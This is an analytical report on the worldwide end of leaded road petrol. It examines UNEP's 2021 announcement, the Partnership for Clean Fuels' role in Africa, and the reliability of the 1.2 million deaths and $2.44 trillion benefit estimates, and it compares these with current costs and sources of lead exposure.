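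On 21 June 2021, Algeria's energy minister, Mohamed Arkab, announced that unleaded would be the only petrol on sale from 1 July, at the existing price of 45 dinars a litre, according to The Maghreb Times (2021). The head of the fuel regulator, Rachid Nadil, said at the same event that the changeover had begun nearly a year earlier. Refineries had stopped making leaded petrol, and workers had cleaned the lead residues out of the tanks. Sonatrach could now make more than 4 million tonnes of petrol a year, against demand of 3.74 million. The refineries also made extra unleaded petrol to prevent shortages on the day of the switch, Nadil said, according to Africa Defense Forum's *Algeria Joins World in Outlawing Leaded Gasoline*.

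The concern that unleaded petrol would damage engines arose in Algeria too. Arkab said older vehicles could use the new fuel, but *Converting an engine running on leaded gasoline to an unleaded engine*, an article on the Algerian motoring site CockpitDZ, warned that old engines, and some recent ones built for leaded markets, needed lead to protect their valve seats. The government went ahead, and Naftal stopped distributing leaded petrol on 1 July.

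### How UNEP knew, and what its announcement left out

A government declared its country unleaded by sending the Clearing House a formal letter. The Clearing House then looked for confirmation from other sources, including the commercial fuel database. It also carried out limited sampling and tested some people's blood for lead. EPA's evaluators thought these results supported the governments' claims, but cautioned that they were not representative of any country's petrol.

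The evidence is therefore stronger for some countries than for others. In Algeria, the minister, the regulator and the local motoring press all described the same change, and outsiders had only one state refiner and one main state distributor to watch. A false or mistaken letter from North Korea would have been much harder to detect.

UNEP worded its August 2021 announcement to match this evidence, saying that drivers could no longer "legally" fill a tank with leaded petrol. That claim would hold even if some smuggled or leftover fuel were sold illegally, although the fuel would still poison people.

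The announcement covered only road vehicles. UNEP's campaign page specifies "automotive" leaded petrol, but some news outlets dropped the qualification. A Michigan Public (2021) photo caption said the world was "no longer using the toxic fuel". Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* notes that some small piston-engine aircraft still burned it. At UNEP's online celebration, EPA deputy administrator Janet McCabe said her agency was monitoring the effects of aviation lead near airports, according to The Irish Times' *UN hosts online 'celebration' to mark end of leaded petrol*.

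Ending sales of leaded petrol does not remove the lead that cars have already released. Research from Imperial College London, published in 2021 and cited by the Irish Times, found that airborne particles still contained far more lead than the natural background level. Old roadside dust and soil are one likely source.

### How much faster did countries switch?

All 86 countries that the partnership supported gave up leaded petrol, but so did 31 others without its help. Many of the 86 would presumably have switched eventually anyway, so the partnership's influence depends on how much earlier they switched because of it.

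UNEP's evaluation office commissioned two consultants to study the partnership's effect in sub-Saharan Africa. In *Outcome and Influence Evaluation of the UNEP Based Partnership for Clean Fuels*, which UNEP first issued in 2010, Todd and Todd (2017) estimated that without the partnership the region would have needed at least ten years to phase out leaded petrol, instead of five. They called this estimate "very conservative" because so little had happened before the Dakar conference of June 2001.

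The estimates in tonnes compare the switch with a scenario in which the region carried on as before while demand for petrol grew. On that basis, the switch avoided 17,745 tonnes a year at the end of 2005, 20,138 tonnes in 2010 and 23,071 tonnes in 2015. The cumulative total was about 90,000 tonnes by mid-2010, 190,690 by 2015 and 304,770 by 2020.

The executive summary describes these as tonnes of leaded petrol, which cannot be right. A litre of petrol weighs about three-quarters of a kilogram, so 17,745 tonnes is roughly 24 million litres, or about two tablespoons a year for each of the region's 733 million people. Algeria alone used more than 200 times as much petrol in 2019. The numbers make sense as tonnes of lead, or possibly of TEL. At 0.8 grams per litre, the limit in most of the region, 17,745 tonnes of lead would be enough for about 22 billion litres of petrol, or 30 litres per person.

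The total has a second error. Todd and Todd concluded that the partnership saved at least 190,000 tonnes if the switch would otherwise have taken ten years instead of five. But that five-year delay would have run from the end of 2005 to the end of 2010, when their running total was only about 100,000 tonnes. The 190,000 figure is their total for 2015, which assumes a delay of nearly ten years.

Even 100,000 tonnes is probably too high for a five-year delay. It assumes that every country would have kept using leaded petrol until the last day and then stopped at once. If consumption had instead fallen steadily to zero over those five years, the saving would have been about half as large.

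These errors affect the tonnage but not the estimate of five years. However, that estimate does not isolate the partnership's effect. Todd and Todd compared the region's progress before and after the Dakar conference, which took place 15 months before the partnership was formed, so their estimate also includes the effects of the Dakar Declaration, the World Bank's programme and anyone else pushing for the change. They acknowledged that they could not attribute the phase-out to UNEP or the partnership, though they thought it "clear" that it would have taken far longer without them. De Jong told Down To Earth that the declaration was one of the reasons for success.

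The declaration bound no government, so somebody had to follow it up. All 48 countries that still sold leaded petrol met the deadline, including more than 20 that had taken no part in the declaration. The partnership's workshops and local campaigns are a plausible reason these countries switched in time. Shared refineries are another, because a country that buys petrol from a neighbour has to switch when the neighbour does.

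EPA's evaluation does little to settle what the partnership changed. It took the partnership's large role in Africa as given, partly because of Todd and Todd's findings, so the two evaluations don't independently confirm each other. Sixteen of its 41 interviewees represented EPA or UNEP. Its sample questions for campaign groups asked what would have been different without the partnership, but the evaluators had decided in advance not to assess the partnership's influence.

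Comparing the partnership's countries with the 31 that switched alone would also be unfair, because the partnership concentrated on the region that had made the least progress. Without help, its countries might well have switched more slowly than others. A better test would compare similar countries that received different amounts of support, but neither evaluation did this.

The partnership probably still brought the switch forward by several years in sub-Saharan Africa. Almost nothing had changed there before 2001, even though unleaded petrol had been on sale elsewhere for decades, and then 48 countries switched within five years. The partnership deserves some of the credit, but the evidence does not show how much. Its effect elsewhere is even less certain. EPA's evaluators noted in 2011 that nobody had thoroughly studied its influence outside Africa, and they interviewed only three people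 from the region that includes Algeria, Iraq and Yemen.

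## The claim of 1.2 million deaths and $2.45 trillion a year

In August 2021 UNEP announced that ending leaded petrol would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and save the world economy $2.44 trillion, which some reports give as $2.45 trillion. Both figures come from a study that UNEP commissioned. Thomas Hatfield, who chaired the department of environmental and occupational health at California State University, Northridge, and his student Peter Tsai reported their results in 2010 and published them in December 2011 as *Global Benefits From the Phaseout of Leaded Fuel*. In October 2011 NRDC called the analysis "independent" in a press release, *United Nations Declares Victory in Global Eradication of Leaded Gasoline*, and did not mention that UNEP had commissioned it.

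### From American benefits to a world total

Tsai and Hatfield took no measurements of their own. They reviewed earlier research, most of it on the United States, and picked the studies they considered most accurate. LEAD Action News (2013), the newsletter of an Australian charity, lists the benefits they counted: better health and fewer early deaths, higher IQ and therefore higher lifetime earnings, and less violent crime. They then scaled the American benefits up by the size of the world economy:

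World benefit = US benefit × (world GDP ÷ US GDP)

This effectively assumes that every country gains the same percentage of its GDP. Their best estimate was $2.44 trillion a year, or about 4% of world GDP, with a range of $1.74 trillion to $2.83 trillion. That range understates the uncertainty, because the estimates they reviewed ran from $1 trillion to $6 trillion. The United States then produced a little under a quarter of the world's output, so the best estimate implies an American benefit of between $550 billion and $600 billion a year.

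The study's summary, which EPA's evaluators reprinted, estimates that over a million adult deaths and over 125,000 child deaths are prevented each year. In their own summary, the evaluators give the figure as "close to 1.1 million", which probably counts only adults.

The digest puts the IQ points saved by the phase-out at 322 million a year, while the summary puts them at "over 300,000", about a thousandth as many. The larger figure must be right. About 135 million children are born each year, so it works out to a little over two points per child, while 300,000 would be one point for every 450 children. Other estimates are also in the hundreds of millions. Attina and Trasande (2013) estimated in *Economic Costs of Childhood Lead Exposure in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* that children born each year in those countries still lost about 406 million points to lead from all sources. JD Supra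 reports an estimate that Americans had lost 824 million points by 2015. Perhaps someone copied the number from a table in thousands and left off the last three zeros.

Hatfield told Environment News Service in 2011, "We all felt that these numbers were too high," and said that a gain of 4% of GDP had seemed too good to be true. He defended the total by saying that other research supported the approach and that leading experts had reviewed the work. He also argued that trillions were the right scale for a change that had taken decades. Peer review gives some reassurance about the method, but it does not make up for the thin evidence from outside the United States.

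EPA stated in a disclaimer that it had not checked the study's technical accuracy, took no position on its method and did not endorse its findings. The disclaimer was not a criticism of the study, and the agency's evaluators still repeated the numbers.

### What the total covers

The $2.44 trillion is the yearly difference between a world without leaded petrol and one that kept using it. It therefore includes the gains from every switch made before the partnership existed, including the American phase-out that began in the 1970s. Most of the estimated benefit is in rich countries because the method scales benefits by GDP. A UNEP summary quoted in LEAD Action News' *Urgent need to cut the leaded petrol supply chain* (2011) puts the gain for Africa, where the partnership did most of its work, at $92 billion a year, which is less than 4% of the total.

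Some announcements confused the benefits already achieved with those still to come. In 2011, when six countries still sold leaded petrol, NRDC said the phase-out was already saving more than 1.2 million lives a year. Ten years later, UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a ‘milestone for multilateralism’* said the world could expect to gain $2.45 trillion a year now that leaded petrol was gone. But Algeria, the last country to switch, has only about 0.2% of the world's GDP, so the same method would give a gain of about $5 billion a year from its switch. Even that is too high, because some Algerian drivers already used unleaded petrol.

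UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the deaths prevented would be from heart disease, strokes and cancer. But cancer was apparently not part of the calculation, since Environment News Service reported that including it might raise the benefits further.

A very rough estimate of the partnership's own effect in Africa is $460 billion, which is the $92 billion multiplied by the five years that Todd and Todd thought the region had saved. The estimate falls by about half if leaded petrol would otherwise have disappeared gradually. Both inputs are weak, and the partnership was not solely responsible for saving the five years. Still, 1% of the lower figure would be $2.3 billion, whereas the whole lead campaign cost about $6 million, not counting what refiners and drivers paid.

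### Blood lead and deaths

The link between lead in petrol and lead in blood is the best-established part of the calculation. In the 17 studies that Angrand and colleagues built on, the median correlation between the two was 0.94. The correlation alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two things that fall over the same years will correlate. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 although the lead content of petrol did not change. Other sources of lead may have shrunk, or laboratories may have become better at measuring it.

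Angrand and colleagues did not grade the studies for quality, and only four of the studies were from Africa. Those four showed lower blood lead levels than studies from Europe and the Americas for the same concentration of lead in petrol, possibly because Africans burned less petrol.

Motor racing provides a cleaner test of whether lead in petrol kills. Two American racing organisations, NASCAR and ARCA, switched to unleaded fuel in 2007. A three-hour race on leaded fuel can release as much lead as an average airport does in a year, so the switch removed a large source of lead near racetracks without affecting other places. Hollingsworth and Rudik (2020) found that leaded racing fuel had raised lead levels in the air, the share of children with elevated blood lead and the death rate among elderly people. They valued the avoided deaths among elderly people alone at $2.2 billion a year.

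Their result is strong evidence that lead from petrol kills people even at fairly low concentrations in the air. It cannot show how many people leaded road petrol killed worldwide, and researchers disagree widely even about how many deaths lead causes now. The World Bank's *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (2023) attributes about 5.5 million deaths from cardiovascular disease in 2019 to lead from all sources. The Global Burden of Disease project put the number for that year at under a million, mainly because it counted only the deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure. Tsai and Hatfield's 1.2 million is plausible by comparison, but it could be several times too high or too low.

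### IQ, earnings and crime

The racing switch has also helped researchers study children's learning. Hollingsworth and other colleagues found that children exposed to more lead over time achieved less in elementary school, according to Ohio State University's *Study from Ohio State reveals social cost of leaded gasoline* (2025). The effect may be large in poorer countries. Inkstick's *Burying the Lead* reports an estimate that cutting blood lead to American levels in 34 countries would close about a fifth of the gap between their average test scores and a global benchmark.

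Converting IQ into money is less certain. Resources' *Measuring the Benefits of Reduced Exposure to Lead* explains that economists used to overestimate how much cognitive ability raises earnings. An older study found that falling lead exposure between the mid-1970s and the late 1990s had added $110 billion to $320 billion to the lifetime productivity of each year's American newborns. Newer evidence on earnings lowers that estimate to between $70 billion and $150 billion.

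*Impact of in utero airborne lead exposure on long-run adult socio-economic outcomes* (2023) avoids the problem by linking prenatal exposure to airborne lead directly to adult earnings, without using IQ. It estimates that American workers gained about $252 billion in 2020, or a little over 1% of GDP, as Medical Xpress (2023) reported. That calculation covers only people under 45, so the gain should grow as older workers retire. It is still well short of 4% of GDP, and prevented deaths and crimes would have to make up most of the difference.

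The value assigned to prevented deaths usually reflects what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. This is a reasonable way to value safety, but nobody receives the money as income, so it is misleading to say that the world economy "saves" $2.44 trillion.

Crime is the weakest component. Tsai and Hatfield credited the phase-out with preventing about 58 million crimes a year. Lead impairs attention and makes children more likely to be aggressive, so there is good reason to expect some effect on crime, but the size of that effect is disputed. In an article that LEAD Action News reprinted in 2013, the journalist Kevin Drum wrote that petrol lead might explain as much as 90% of the rise and fall in American violent crime. In *The lead-crime hypothesis* (2022), Higney, Hanley and Moro pooled 542 estimates from 24 studies and found that the published literature exaggerates the effect,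 because studies with striking results are more likely to be published. After correcting for this, they concluded that falling lead exposure might account for 7% to 28% of the drop in American homicide.

Attina and Trasande left crime out of their estimate for poorer countries because the evidence came only from industrialised ones. Tsai and Hatfield included crime in their worldwide total, but had no firmer basis for doing so.

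### Does scaling by GDP suit poor countries?

Tsai and Hatfield argued that scaling by GDP was the most accurate method available. The method could produce estimates that are too high or too low for poor countries. People there burned less petrol, but it often contained more lead. Their populations are also younger, so fewer people are old enough to die of heart disease, but more are children, whose brains lead can damage.

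An IQ point may also add less to income where there are few skilled jobs. But Attina and Trasande, who also used American earnings data, thought they had probably underestimated losses in fast-growing economies such as China, where skills are becoming more valuable. They warned that most research on blood lead and IQ comes from rich countries, and that children elsewhere may respond differently to lead because they have different illnesses.

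Scaling by GDP can give a rough world total, since a few large economies account for most of it, but this method estimates the benefit in any one country poorly. The figure of $92 billion for Africa is especially doubtful.

### What lead still costs

Lead still does a great deal of harm. The World Bank study puts lead's cost in 2019 at $6 trillion, or 7% of world GDP, and at more than 10% of GDP in low- and middle-income countries, according to Pure Earth (2023), a charity that works on pollution. A 2025 review led by Mengli Chen puts the cost of childhood exposure alone at $3.4 trillion a year, according to Down To Earth's *Lead exposure in children costs world $3.4 trillion a year, study warns*. *How Much Economic Productivity Does Lead Exposure Cost the World?*, from the charity Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), gives a much lower figure. It updates Attina and Trasande's estimate,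 and so counts only lost earnings in low- and middle-income countries.

| Estimate | What it counts | Cost or benefit per year | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and Hatfield | Benefit of removing lead from petrol | $2.44 trillion | 4% |
| Attina and Trasande | Children's lost earnings in poorer countries, 2008 blood lead | $977 billion | 1.20% |
| LEEP | The same, updated to 2019 | $906 billion | 0.68% |
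| World Bank | IQ loss and cardiovascular deaths worldwide, 2019 | $6 trillion | 7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Childhood exposure worldwide | $3.4 trillion | 2% |

The percentages are easier to compare than the dollars, because some of the estimates adjust for lower prices in poor countries. The World Bank's 7% does not mean that lead now does more harm than leaded petrol once did. The World Bank's estimate includes far more deaths than most others, and it covers the cost of the lead that remains, while Tsai and Hatfield estimated the benefit of removing lead from petrol. Blood lead data are also poor in many countries, and LEEP's analysts found that switching datasets sometimes changed their results drastically.

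### Where the lead comes from now

Most lead today goes into batteries, and demand for them was the main reason world lead consumption rose from 4.7 million tonnes in 1970 to about 7.1 million in 2004. Many poor countries recycle old batteries in workshops that break them open and melt down the lead with few controls, which spreads dust and fumes. Crawfurd, Hu and Mitchell estimate in *Beyond Hot Spots* that this recycling accounts for about a third of exposure in low- and lower-middle-income countries, though with wide uncertainty. Most of the harm comes from small doses to very large numbers of people, rather than from severe poisoning near the workshops.

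Manufacturers in many countries still put lead in house paint, which turns into dust that children swallow. Some spice traders colour turmeric with lead chromate, a bright yellow pigment. Lead also gets into food from glazed pottery and from cooking pots cast from scrap metal. Coal burning produced about 30% of the world's airborne lead emissions between 2005 and 2012, according to extracts from Chen's review in LEAD Action News.

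All this is hard to reconcile with the claim that leaded petrol caused 90% of human exposure to lead, which UN News' *Phase-out of leaded petrol brings huge health and cost benefits* repeated in 2011. If the claim were true and other sources had stayed the same, blood lead should eventually have fallen by about 90% once leaded petrol was gone. It did fall that far in the United States, but not only because leaded petrol was removed.

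Attina and Trasande's model suggests a much smaller drop in poorer countries. It predicts an average blood lead level of 7.33 µg/dL in the year a country finishes phasing out leaded petrol and 6.45 four years later, a fall of only 12%. The model fits the data loosely, many countries had already reduced the lead in their petrol before the final ban, and bones release stored lead for years. Even so, such a small drop suggests other sources of lead were already contributing a lot.

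Growth in battery recycling could explain part of the gap, and so could the disproportionate harm that small amounts of lead do. In Attina and Trasande's calculations, a child whose blood lead falls from 20 to 10 µg/dL gains about 1.9 IQ points, and one whose level falls from 10 to 2 gains about 4.1. Removing most of a population's lead can therefore leave much of the damage in place, so high costs today do not by themselves disprove the 90% figure. The blood measurements are better evidence against it. The figure is probably too high for all human exposure, though petrol may well have caused 90% of exposure in some cities with heavy traffic. It is close to Schwela's estimate of 80–90% for lead in the air, and may have started as a figure for air alone.
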